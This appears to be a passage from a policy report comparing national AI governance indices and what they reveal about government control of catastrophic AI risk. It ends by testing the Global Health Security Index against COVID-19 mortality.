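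The Center also lists AI safety and security among the fastest-growing areas of governance, but objects that much of the new work deals with technical safeguards and gives less attention to harms to people. Only 49 countries have frameworks on AI-enabled misinformation and violence, and the Center found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries.

The published findings report growth in technical work but are too broad to show what that work consists of, or whether it addresses catastrophic risk. A technical safeguard could be an accuracy standard for hospital software or a test of whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon. In 2024, Adams and colleagues promised that the second edition would assess how countries respond to "frontier technologies, such as generative AI". They meant new technologies in general, a much wider category than the most capable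 models.

### The AI and Democratic Values Index

The other prominent responsible-AI index is *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group. It runs to almost 1,500 pages on 80 countries, but its reviewers score each country on only the twelve questions that Puerta Pereira describes, each worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. A total can take only 25 different values, so many countries have to tie, and CAIDP sorts them into tiers.

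Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UK lead the 2025 edition. South Korea is near the top of one responsible-AI index and behind Kyrgyzstan in the other, even though the two indices cover overlapping periods. The difference probably comes mainly from what the two organizations chose to count.

CAIDP designed its twelve metrics to assess whether a country's AI policies fit democratic values. It later revised them to reflect UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and resolutions on facial recognition and generative AI by the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities. The UNESCO recommendation is probably the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because its principles include human oversight. None of these additions is specifically about testing frontier models or stopping a dangerous one.

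CAIDP's most relevant idea is a policy recommendation, separate from the metrics, that governments require human oversight throughout the life of an AI system, "including a Termination Obligation". This duty to shut a system down goes further towards control than anything in the Global Index's guidance on safety. In the short list of recommendations, CAIDP doesn't specify what would trigger the duty or who would enforce it.

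Both details matter because a duty that falls on the developer works only if the developer notices the danger, admits it and can still switch the system off. To be sure of a shutdown, a state would also need its own right to order one and a way to check that the developer had obeyed. An index could include a separate question on each of these. Under CAIDP's present scoring, a single question on termination would decide only a twelfth of the total, and a country with a vague duty and no means of enforcing it might still get 0.5 on that question.

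### The case for measuring rights

The makers of these indices have good reasons for their choice of subject. AI is already hurting people, and researchers can document the cases. In the second edition of the Global Index, the Center points to uses of AI with unacceptable risks in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. The Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes a meeting where participants disagreed about what "AI safety" means. For many of them, particularly those from the Global South, it means first of all addressing current harms, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation. On that view, an index of catastrophic risk would neglect people AI is already harming in favor of hypothetical victims.

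The Global Index also covers countries that other publishers tend to leave out. The first edition included 41 African countries, more than Stanford's Vibrancy Tool covers worldwide. Researchers who live in a country are more likely to find its draft laws and court cases than analysts searching the web from abroad. According to EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, the first edition informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia, though EWMI is one of the Center's partners and has an interest in saying so.

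A better argument, for someone who cares mainly about catastrophes, is that rights help make oversight possible. If a developer hides the results of a worrying test, the public may find out only because an employee speaks out, a journalist can publish, and a court can order the company to hand over documents. All of this is harder in a country that punishes critics. The government can also be the source of the danger, for example by using advanced AI to make its own power permanent. An index that tracks government misuse of AI could give some warning of that, while an audit limited to private developers would miss it. Only 18 percent of countries in the second edition require the disclosure of government AI systems, which is a poor basis for holding either governments or developers accountable.

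This argument justifies including rights in a measure of control, but rights alone are not enough. A free press can expose a hidden test only if someone ran the test. The remedies that the Global Index looks for, such as complaints and compensation, also require someone who knows they have been harmed. When a developer is still training a model, or using it only inside the company, there may be no such person, even if the model is already dangerous.

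Kumar and colleagues warn that an index built on public documents can reward transparent governments more than effective ones. Researchers would find few documents from a government that tested frontier models well, or checked how developers guard them against theft, but kept the details secret. They would find at least one from a government that only published an ethics guideline.

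## What do OECD.AI and counts of AI laws show?

The OECD and Stanford University have collected material on AI policy for years. The OECD has turned some of its material into a composite index, while Stanford publishes counts of laws and uses such counts in its Vibrancy Tool.

### The four parts of OECD.AI

OECD.AI is the OECD's website on AI policy. Four of its tools deal with governance, and only one of them scores countries.

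| Tool | Subject | Main source of information | Scores countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of national AI policies | Strategies, programs, public bodies and rules | Governments | No |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Harm from AI, and events that could have led to harm | News reports | No |
| Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework | How developers of advanced AI manage risks | The developers | No |
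| OECD.AI Index | How far countries have put the OECD's recommendations into practice | 28 indicators | Yes |

Officials in each country supply much of the information in the policy database. A statute with criminal penalties and a training course for civil servants can each be an entry. A country's list may be long because it has done a great deal or because an official diligently keeps the list up to date.

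The incidents monitor looks more promising for catastrophic risk because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Such near misses may be the only warning before a catastrophe. But the monitor depends on what journalists report and on the languages it can process. In 2024 the OECD began working with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority to document incidents in Arabic, according to the OECD's *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*. A later rise in recorded incidents in Arabic-speaking countries could come entirely from this wider coverage. The monitor would also miss a dangerous capability that a developer finds in an unreleased model and tells nobody about, because there would be no news report to collect.

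The Hiroshima framework, which grew out of a G7 process that Japan began in 2023, is the only one of the four designed specifically for advanced AI. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* explains that organizations developing such systems "can participate by submitting a report", and that the aim is to make their safeguards easier to compare. Developers write the reports themselves, and participation is voluntary. The reports could be useful evidence about companies, but they are poor evidence about governments, since a developer may report in detail even if its government has no power to check what it wrote.

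The OECD has also published policy papers on these subjects. The law firm White & Case's tracker of AI regulation, *AI Watch*, lists one from November 2024 on future AI risks and one from February 2025 on a common reporting framework. Such papers can influence governments, but they don't show which governments have acted.

### What the OECD.AI Index scores

The OECD (2026) published the technical paper on its Index on 19 February. The Index rests on the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which member governments adopted in 2019 and updated in May 2024. The Recommendation has ten principles. Five are values for the people and organizations that build or use AI, and five are policy recommendations to governments. The Index covers the policy recommendations, which the OECD lists as follows:

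1. Investing in AI research and development
2. Fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI
3. Shaping an enabling, interoperable governance and policy environment
4. Building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labor market
5. International cooperation for trustworthy AI

Each recommendation forms one component of the Index. Each component has sub-components, and each sub-component has one or more indicators. The technical paper gives a total of 28 indicators. It also describes how the builders filled gaps in the data, normalised the figures and weighted them (OECD, 2026, foreword).

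The OECD's *AI Index*, an early outline of the project, proposed a measure that would cover all ten principles and as many countries as possible, in time for the 2024 review of the Recommendation. The finished Index covers five principles and only OECD members, and it came out 21 months after the Recommendation was updated.

The missing half matters here because one of the five values concerns robustness, security and safety. Since 2024 it has called for ways to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm, which is the part of the Recommendation closest to catastrophic-risk control. The OECD had a reasonable ground for starting with the other half, since a national index should presumably score what governments do, and the values are mostly addressed to developers and users. But an index could also score whether a government requires developers to build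 in a way of shutting a system down, and whether it checks that they have done so.

None of the OECD's summaries of the Index mentions an indicator on the safety of advanced AI. The shortest lists national AI capabilities, policy implementation, research, infrastructure, jobs and skills. Such an indicator would fit best under the third or fifth recommendation, for example as a question about whether a country has an AI safety institute. If all 28 indicators had equal weight, each would account for less than 4 percent of the total.

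The Index avoids one weakness of the readiness indices, their reliance on general proxies such as postal reliability. The OECD uses AI-specific data wherever it can, and states that the Index doesn't measure overall AI readiness. But three of the five recommendations are about investment, the conditions for AI to grow, and skills, so a country can raise much of its score by expanding its AI sector.

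According to a Ukrainian summary, the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), the OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024 and found marked differences between countries and between components. The OECD also tested how robust and sensitive those results were, though such tests can't show whether the 28 indicators were the right ones.

The two years are a problem for anyone interested in frontier AI because most of the relevant law is newer. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, California passed its law on large developers that September, and South Korea's AI act took effect in January 2026. The United States would have looked better in 2024 than soon afterwards, because in early 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included reporting requirements for advanced models.

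China has no score because it isn't an OECD member. The OECD hopes to extend the Index to other governments that have adopted the Recommendation and to members of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. China belongs to neither group, so the expansion wouldn't include it.

The OECD says the Index is not intended to rank countries and does not give an absolute measure of how far a country has carried out the Recommendation. It also advises care when comparing one year with the next, because the indicators may change.

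Governments also had a say in how the OECD measured them. An expert group that included Stanford and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre met eight times over two years, and the OECD presented the method and results five times to a working party on AI governance. In the early outline, the OECD promised a method that governments would endorse. Their involvement should make ministries more willing to accept the results and act on them. It could also make it hard to add an indicator that several members expected to fail, such as whether a government could stop its largest AI company from training a model.

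### How Stanford counts laws and debates

Counting laws takes much less judgement than building a composite index. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI uses data from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert to count national laws related to AI in the G20, a group of large economies, including only laws that have passed. G20 countries passed none in 2016 and 11 in 2025. Over the whole period, the United States passed 25 and South Korea 17, followed by Japan, France and Italy with 9 or 10 each. China, India and Canada passed one each.

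Stanford warns readers not to judge significance by the number of laws, since one major law can have more effect than dozens of narrow ones. Digital Watch's *South Korea leads AI patents per capita*, a summary of Stanford's report, says that the country's several AI laws place it "among the leading economies in developing governance frameworks to support innovation". That may be accurate, but the number of laws doesn't establish it.

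Stanford has also counted mentions of AI in parliaments by searching debate records for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. The 2026 report's policy chapter has no section on these mentions. It measures attention in the US Congress by the number of witnesses at hearings on AI. That number rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025.

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses both kinds of count. Puerta Pereira lists three indicators in the tool's policy and governance pillar: whether a country has a national AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed, and how often its legislature mentions AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) explains that a panel of experts chose the default weights. The tool also offers a sub-index for "Policy, Governance, and Public Engagement".

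A strategy is the easiest of the three indicators for a country to satisfy. Stanford HAI takes its data on strategies partly from Oxford Insights and describes strategies as evidence of "policy intent rather than actual progress". As more countries publish one, the indicator distinguishes less between them, and most of the difference in policy pillar scores comes from the number of laws and the amount of talk about AI.

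Imagine two countries that each have a strategy and get 50 points for legislative mentions. The first has passed 25 minor laws on subjects such as AI in schools and AI-generated advertising. The second has passed a single statute that lets officials inspect frontier developers and halt dangerous training. If the three indicators have equal weights, and the min-max scale for laws runs from 0 to 25, the pillar scores are:

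first country: (100 + 100 + 50) / 3 = 83.3

second country: (100 + 4 + 50) / 3 = 51.3

The weights and mention scores here are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. A user who distrusts the law count can set its weight to zero in the Vibrancy Tool. That would remove the first country's advantage but give the second no credit for its powers, because a count of laws doesn't record what those laws allow officials to do.

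### What different laws do to the count

Stanford HAI describes several real measures from 2025 that show how much can hide behind a single unit in a count.

| Measure | In the G20 law count? | Who has to act or hold back | Effect on government power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Yes | Online platforms | None to speak of |
| Japan's AI promotion act | Yes | Government, research institutions and businesses | Small |
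| California's SB 53 | No, a state law | Large model developers | More information about safety and incidents |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | No, a state law | Government | Less power to restrict computing |
| US executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI" | No, an executive order | Federal agencies | Less, because agencies must drop earlier actions that conflict with it |

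The first two count equally. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a report. Its penalties are serious, but the harm it addresses is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Japan's act covers much more but is weaker. It requires a national AI plan and sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to coordinate policy. The South Korean newspaper Herald Business describes the act as deliberately light on companies, which must adopt governance frameworks and keep their systems fair and safe but are not told how to comply and face no strong sanctions.

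Counts of AI laws also include laws that reduce the state's power over AI. A count of state laws gives Montana's act the same weight as California's SB 53, although Montana's act lets the government restrict people's use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A court might well accept preventing a catastrophe as such an interest, but an official trying to act quickly would have to be ready to prove it.

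The same thing happens with regulations, which Stanford counts separately for the United States. The number of AI-related regulations rose from 1 in 2016 to 58 in 2025, even though federal policy turned against regulation that year. Of the 58, 28 came from the Executive Office of the President. The 2025 examples include the order that replaced Biden's policy, another that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a rule on exports of advanced chips and certain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The government withdrew the export rule in May 2025.

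The number of AI laws also depends on how legislatures draft them. Stanford counts an omnibus act as one law even if it has many provisions on AI. In September 2025 Italy passed a single law that covers national strategy, user safeguards, copyright and penalties. On one day in October, California enacted separate bills on companion chatbots, the labeling of AI-generated content, and deepfakes. If Italy's parliament had split its law into four, Italy's total would have risen by three with no change in anyone's duties.

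National totals also depend on which level of government makes a country's AI laws. US states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, six times as many as Congress had passed in ten years, although Stanford uses different methods for the two counts. California alone has passed 62 since 2016. A federal country can therefore look inactive even when its states are passing many laws. In Europe, much of the law that binds AI developers in France, Germany and Italy comes from the EU, which has no entry in Stanford's list of countries. Yet the EU is a member of the G20, and its AI Act is probably the most important AI law that any G20 member has passed.

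China's total of one is misleading for a similar reason. In March 2025 Chinese regulators issued mandatory rules on labeling AI-generated content, but these rules are not an act of the legislature. Anyone who took the totals at face value would conclude that China regulates AI about as much as India and far less than France.

Older laws are probably the most serious omission for catastrophic risk. Biden's reporting requirements for advanced models relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Governments may also be able to use their powers over exports, national security or emergencies against a dangerous model, and few of the laws granting those powers mention AI. The number of AI statutes a government has passed therefore may not show whether it has the power to intervene. Stanford's state count can easily miss older laws of this kind because it includes only bills whose final text contains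 the phrase "artificial intelligence".

### Alarm, enthusiasm and attention

Mentions of AI in debates are even harder to interpret than laws. A search for "artificial intelligence" picks up a minister's promise of tax breaks for AI companies as readily as a backbencher's call to ban the most powerful models. It also tends to find more mentions in a parliament that meets often and publishes full transcripts.

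The data on congressional witnesses are more useful because Stanford HAI records who spoke and on what subject. Between the Congress that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 to 37 percent, while government's fell from 35 to 10 percent and universities' from 26 to 15 percent. A mixed group that includes civil society made up the other 38 percent in the later Congress. These figures suggest that legislators now depend more on companies for information about AI, which is relevant to oversight even though the total number of witnesses isn't.

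The subjects of the hearings are less clear. Across both chambers, 113 witnesses spoke at hearings on general AI governance and 74 at hearings on national security and defense. A national security hearing might have covered how to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or how to build better models than China, and some probably covered both.

Counts work best for tracking one country's attention to AI over time, if the method stays the same. The jump in congressional witnesses between 2022 and 2023 fits the arrival of widely used AI chatbots in late 2022, and the growth in state laws from fewer than 10 in 2020 to 150 in 2025 shows that American AI legislation has been happening in the states. Comparisons between editions are less reliable because Stanford changed its method for the 2026 report, which covers only the G20. Stanford warns that the figures may not match the previous year's.

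A count also provides a list of documents that someone can read and sort, most simply by whether they are binding. The Global Center on AI Governance does this in the second edition of its responsible-AI index, and can therefore show that soft law is much more common in poorer countries. Transparency is the index's strongest subject, with some kind of framework in 58 percent of countries, but a plain total would count voluntary advice on transparency the same as a legal duty.

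Scoring policies only by whether they are binding would still rank the Take It Down Act above a voluntary agreement to test frontier models, so whoever scores them would also have to record whom each law targets and what powers it gives officials. None of the indices described so far publishes such scores for frontier AI. Lawyers would have to read each statute, including older ones, and decide whether a phrase such as "appropriate measures" would allow an official to halt training. Competent lawyers might disagree about that until a court ruled on it.

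The coding would also have to stay current. Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws in May 2024, then delayed its main compliance dates to mid-2026 while legislators considered changes. Texas passed its own in 2025 after removing most of the duties on private companies from the original bill. Stanford counts each as one law in the year it passed.

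## Why do indices rank the United States and China so differently?

Most frontier developers work in the United States or China, so a ranking of countries by their control over catastrophic AI risk would have to rank these two correctly. Existing indices disagree on both. Iida and colleagues rank the United States first and China eighth for government readiness. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranks China first and the United States second. In the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, neither country is in the top 15, and China scores lower than Kyrgyzstan.

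Stanford's ranks in the table come from Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) and predate the change of US administration. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) gives the latest results of the AI and Democratic Values Index. Rotenberg founded the organization that publishes the index. The last row shows a newer index from Fudan University in Shanghai, announced in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026).

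| Index | Edition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | 2025, corrected January 2026 | 1st of 195 (88.36) | 8th (about 76.27, calculated) |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | November 2024 | 1st | 2nd |
| AI Preparedness Index (IMF) | 2023 data | No figure | No figure |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 2026 | 53.34; 21st to 34th of 135 (inferred) | 43.58; 41st or lower (inferred) |
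| AI and Democratic Values Index | 2026 | Tier III of five | Tier IV |
| OECD.AI Index | 2023 and 2024 results | No figure | Not covered |
| AGILE Index | 2025 | 2nd of 40 (above 60) | 1st (above 60) |
| Global AI Governance Index (Fudan) | 2026 | 1st of 40 (77.5) | 2nd (71.4) |

"No figure" means the comparison lacks a figure for that country. It doesn't mean the publisher left the country out. China is "not covered" by the OECD.AI Index because it isn't an OECD member.

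The ranks for the United States and China are inferred, because the Global Center on AI Governance published world ranks only for the top 15 countries, along with scores for the leaders in each region. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* puts Nigeria, which scored 45.93, in 38th place. Five countries outside the top 15 scored higher than the United States, so it ranks 21st at best. Costa Rica, Kyrgyzstan and South Korea scored between the United States and Nigeria, so the United States ranks 34th at worst. New Zealand and Singapore scored less than Nigeria but more than China, so China ranks 41st at best.

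### Concepts and indicators

The largest differences come from what each publisher set out to measure. The United States leads on indices of readiness and vibrancy because it has the companies, the researchers and the computing power. Both countries do much worse on indices of human rights or democratic values, since a country can build the best models in the world and still do little to protect people from them.

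The concept an index measures also determines which events can change a country's score. Rotenberg says the United States fell to Tier III because the Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI and retreated from international commitments. Neither change reduced the country's data center capacity, so it could fall in his index and still rank first for readiness.

Indices that measure similar concepts can still rank countries differently because they use different indicators. Zeng and colleagues say the United States lost first place mainly because its policy on AI legislation became more lenient, and they cite the revoked executive order as their example. Stanford's policy pillar would not have registered the revocation directly, because it counts laws but not executive orders. Zeng and colleagues credit China with "more consistent and stable" policies, and their review of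 legislation includes special regulations for particular fields, which Stanford's count leaves out.

In the AI and Democratic Values Index, four of the twelve metrics cover whether a country has endorsed a particular text: the OECD's AI Principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and guidance on privacy. The United States signed the Council of Europe treaty in 2024, and Rotenberg says the current administration has effectively abandoned its commitments. A country can keep its credit for endorsing a text after it stops trying to carry it out, although other metrics cover implementation.

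State laws further complicate the American score. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggests that state lawmaking may have held up the country's position while the White House turned to deregulation. An index's publisher has to decide whether laws such as California's should count towards a national score, a problem that is much smaller for China.

### One dataset, two orders

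Iida and colleagues published all the pillar scores for the readiness index, so we can see how much its results can depend on the choice of indicators. The last column of the table below uses the pillar weights that reproduce their published totals.

| Pillar | United States | China | Points added to the US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 92.50 | 92.50 | 0 |
| AI Infrastructure | 91.77 | 78.36 | 3.35 |
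| Governance | 82.50 | 91.14 | −1.30 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 92.87 | 49.02 | 6.58 |
| Development and Diffusion | 88.16 | 74.67 | 3.37 |
| Resilience | 78.28 | 77.34 | 0.09 |

The United States leads by 12.1 points overall, but China is well ahead on Governance, and the two are less than a point apart on Resilience. Someone interested in protection might keep only those two pillars. They have weights of 15 and 10 percent in the full index, a ratio of 60 to 40, which gives:

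China: 0.60 × 91.14 + 0.40 × 77.34 = 85.6

United States: 0.60 × 82.50 + 0.40 × 78.28 = 80.8

On this measure China ranks sixth in the world and the United States 14th. China stays ahead unless Resilience makes up more than 90 percent of the combined score. The United States leads in the full index. If the other five pillars kept their relative weights, Governance would have to make up about 65 percent of the total for China to catch up.

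Both results come from the same twelve numbers and hold under large changes in the weights. The disagreement is over which pillars belong in the score, and more data on either country would not resolve it.

### What outsiders can see

More than half of the American lead comes from Public Sector Adoption, where China scores 49.02, below the world average of 54 and barely above Kyrgyzstan's 46.90. That score more plausibly reflects what a British consultancy could find out about the Chinese government's use of AI than how much the government uses it.

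Iida and colleagues write that China's position in the ranking "likely understates its true capabilities". They attribute this to limited openness about government projects, restricted access to data on deployment, and a technology sector that runs largely apart from Western platforms. They think the gap with the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranking shows, and that China may already lead in some areas.

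A modest correction would change the ranking. Ten more points for Public Sector Adoption would lift China from eighth to third, just ahead of the UK. About 30 more would bring it roughly to South Korea's score on that pillar and tie it with France for second place.

The makers' warning is about capability and does not apply to oversight. Poor access to evidence probably hides some Chinese uses of AI, but it could also hide rules that nobody enforces, which would make China's Governance score too high. That score may rest mainly on published principles and rules, which outsiders can read without seeing whether officials enforce them.

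Evidence is also missing for countries other than China. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no data for the United States or Germany in the 2025 edition of its Digital Government Index, which covers governments' own use of AI, because neither country took part. Readers can at least see that gap, whereas a score of 49 doesn't show them that any evidence is missing.

The effect of language on scores is harder to separate from the effect of access. Researchers who depend on English sources or translations will miss some Chinese documents and may misread the legal force of others. But language can't explain everything, because the Global Center on AI Governance hired a local expert in each of its 135 countries and still gave China only 43.58. A local expert can read the documents, but may not be able to report freely on what the government does or get officials to talk.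 Researchers could isolate the effect of language by giving the same Chinese rules to two teams, one reading the originals and one reading translations, and comparing their scores.

### Eighth, sixth and 23rd

Within about a year, Oxford Insights ranked China 23rd in its 2024 edition, sixth in the December 2025 version, and eighth after the January 2026 correction.

Iida and colleagues link China's rise from 23rd to growing evidence of its strength, such as its research output and the models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But the 2025 edition also had a new question and a new method, and Spain climbed 18 places in it, three more than China. The ranks alone cannot show how much of China's rise came from changes in China rather than changes to the index.

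China fell from sixth to eighth even though its score went up. Cruz reported a total of 75.55 in December, and the corrected pillar scores give about 76.27. China's rank fell because other countries gained more, including South Korea, which went from eighth to fifth.

The countries ranked fourth to ninth are so close together that small changes can reorder them. On the corrected figures, the Netherlands (4th) has about 77.2 points and Australia (9th) about 75.7, with South Korea, Germany, Singapore and China in between. Ten more points on Public Sector Adoption would add 1.5 points to a country's total, about the gap between the Netherlands and Australia.

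The correction also casts some doubt on the pillar scores. Cruz gave the Philippines' Governance score as 70.84 in December, and in January it was 83.34. The same weights reproduce the country's total in both versions, so Oxford Insights evidently changed the underlying scores and kept the formula. The 12.5-point revision is larger than China's 8.6-point lead over the United States on Governance. The January figures may well be right, but for a month readers had no way of knowing that the December ones were wrong.

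### The publisher's standpoint

A Chinese team ranks China first, while a British consultancy ranks it eighth and the UK third. One possible explanation is that publishers favor their own side. Zeng and colleagues work at institutes in Beijing and receive money from a national science program and the city's science and technology commission. The Global Center on AI Governance is South African, but much of its funding comes from Canada and the British foreign ministry.

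A simple bias toward the home country doesn't fit the results very well. Fudan's researchers are also Chinese, and they rank the United States first by 6.1 points. Zeng and colleagues ranked the United States ahead of China in their previous edition. Rotenberg's organization is American and places the United States in the third of five tiers. The Global Index on Responsible AI is based in South Africa, which isn't among the six African countries that scored above the world average in it.

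Publishers' standpoints probably have more influence on what they choose to count. Fudan's team made "inclusiveness" one of four equally weighted dimensions, and its index counts the supply of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and help for poorer countries with digital infrastructure. China scores highest in the world on inclusiveness, at 75.1, and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance presents the results as evidence for a "Chinese approach" to AI governance. An American team might have left these items out, and a Chinese team would be unlikely to build an index around the Council of Europe's treaty.

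By a rough estimate from the published figures, this choice narrowed the American lead over China by at least two points but did not change their order. If each total is the average of the four dimensions, China averages 70.2 on the three dimensions other than inclusiveness. The United States scored no more than 75.1 on inclusiveness, so it must average at least 78.3 on the other three. Without inclusiveness, the American lead would therefore be at least 8.1 points instead of 6.1.

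Inclusiveness is still a reasonable thing to measure. An index of democratic values also has a standpoint, but its publisher states it in the title. A general name such as "AI governance" is more likely to mislead readers because it gives them little idea of the choices behind the rank.

### Which differences are real

Some of the differences reflect facts about the two countries. The United States has a larger AI industry and more computing power, as several indices with different methods show. Its federal government also withdrew an important set of AI rules in 2025, and a publisher in Beijing and one in the United States both lowered its standing as a result. Because the two publishers have such different sympathies, bias is unlikely to explain why both did so.

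Other differences come mostly from how the indices are built. China's exact place between fourth and ninth for readiness means very little, and its low score for government use of AI may largely reflect missing evidence. First or second place in the two Chinese indices depends on which subjects the researchers chose to include. China's lower scores on rights probably reflect both real limits on public accountability and a decision to weight those limits heavily.

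The two countries differ by only 0.94 points on the Resilience pillar, which is the most relevant comparison for catastrophic-risk control. China's lead on Governance is larger, but a government can score well there without any power over frontier developers. Rotenberg says the Trump administration ended AI safety research programs at federal agencies. If he is right, that matters a good deal for control, but none of his twelve metrics measures such research. The closest is whether a country has an independent AI agency.

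The two governments might also stop a dangerous project in quite different ways. Chinese officials may be able to make a company halt its work without relying on any AI law, while American officials might have to use emergency or national security powers and defend their use in court. A comparison of control would have to establish whether either method works, how quickly, and whether anyone in government would learn of the danger in time. China's rankings of first in one index and eighth in another don't help answer these questions.

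## Why do these scores say little about control of catastrophic risk?

The argument against using these scores to judge catastrophic-risk control has five steps:

1. The indices measure the uptake of AI or its common harms, not rare and extreme ones.
2. The largest of them put the same questions to some 130 to 195 countries, although only a few countries host frontier developers.
3. They average their indicators, so a high total can hide a missing power.
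4. Their evidence comes mostly from published documents.
5. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check a score against one.

The scores could still be a good proxy for control of catastrophic risk, even though they don't measure it. There has been no AI disaster that could test this, but there has been a comparable test in public health. One group of researchers scored nearly every country's readiness for a pandemic just before one began.

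### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019. Its 140 questions cover prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", meaning the political, social and economic conditions that make a country vulnerable. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reports an average score of 40.2 out of 100 across the 195 countries.

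The United States came first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, the United States led four of the six categories, and its lowest rank was 19th, in risk environment.

The pandemic was an unusually fair test of the index. The index was built for this kind of disaster, its scores were fixed before the outbreak was known, and the virus then reached nearly every country that had been scored.

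Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, expected high-scoring countries to detect their first case sooner and have fewer deaths. They first looked at the 26 countries that had reported cases by 20 February 2020, when infections outside China still came mostly from travelers. With Nepal excluded as an outlier, the risk of importing the virus by air explained about 63 percent of the variation in how quickly countries detected a case, and adding the preparedness score explained very little more.

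The result for deaths was worse. Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more deaths per million people. The correlation was +0.31 on a scale from −1 to +1, and a valid score should have a negative correlation with deaths. In a fuller model of deaths up to July 2020, the share of people aged 65 and over was a significant predictor and the score was not.

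Other researchers got similar results. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six comparisons from March to October 2020, all with the wrong sign. The largest covered 167 countries and found a correlation of +0.41. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* points out that Jamaica and Fiji had almost eliminated the virus by June 2020, although the index placed them among the least prepared. Taiwan, one of the best performers at that time, had no score.

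The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that the index's main finding was weakness in every country, and that no country was fully prepared. That is a fair answer to anyone who took the U.S. score of 83.5 as a guarantee. It explains why the top-scoring country could suffer badly, but not why it would do worse than countries with much lower scores.

### Correcting the death counts

The early studies had two serious faults, both of which made high-scoring countries look worse. Countries with weak health systems failed to count many of their COVID-19 deaths, and countries with strong ones tend to have older populations, whom the virus killed far more often.

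*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* separates the two effects. For each 10 percent increase in the score, reported death rates 300 days after a country's first case were about 3 percent higher. Death rates were about 7 percent lower after correcting for missing deaths, and about 10 percent lower after also adjusting for age. Only the last figure is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. So prepared countries had looked worse partly because they recorded a larger share of their deaths.

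The most favorable large study is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, who covered 183 countries. They used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which a country can't lower by failing to test for the virus. To allow for age, they calculated a ratio for each country:

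ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at age i × the country's population at age i)

The denominator is the number of people who would have died if the country had had American death rates at every age. Before this adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess death rates was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, negative as the makers of the index had expected. With national income held constant, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, which is about 12 percent of the world average of 1.79.

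NTI helped lead this study of its own index, according to its *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality*. A bigger problem is that the result depends on whose death estimates are used. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research center. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and from *The Economist*, the relation with the overall score disappeared. They report this and suggest that the other two models rely too heavily on officially reported deaths.

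Even with the same institute's estimates, the index isn't always associated with better outcomes. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, used those estimates for 177 countries up to September 2021. They corrected for under-reporting, age, income, body weight and several other factors, and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died. Neither outcome was meaningfully related to the index or its components. Countries where people trust each other and their government had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption.

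The date of the comparison matters too. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries with broadly similar age structures. The correlation between their 2019 index scores and COVID-19 deaths per person was +0.52 in mid-2020, had vanished by the end of that year, and reached −0.71 by the end of 2021. The same scores would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the index in mid-2020 and 18 months later. But national income per person, a simpler measure, was about as strongly correlated with excess deaths in mid-2021 (−0.71) as the index was (−0.69).

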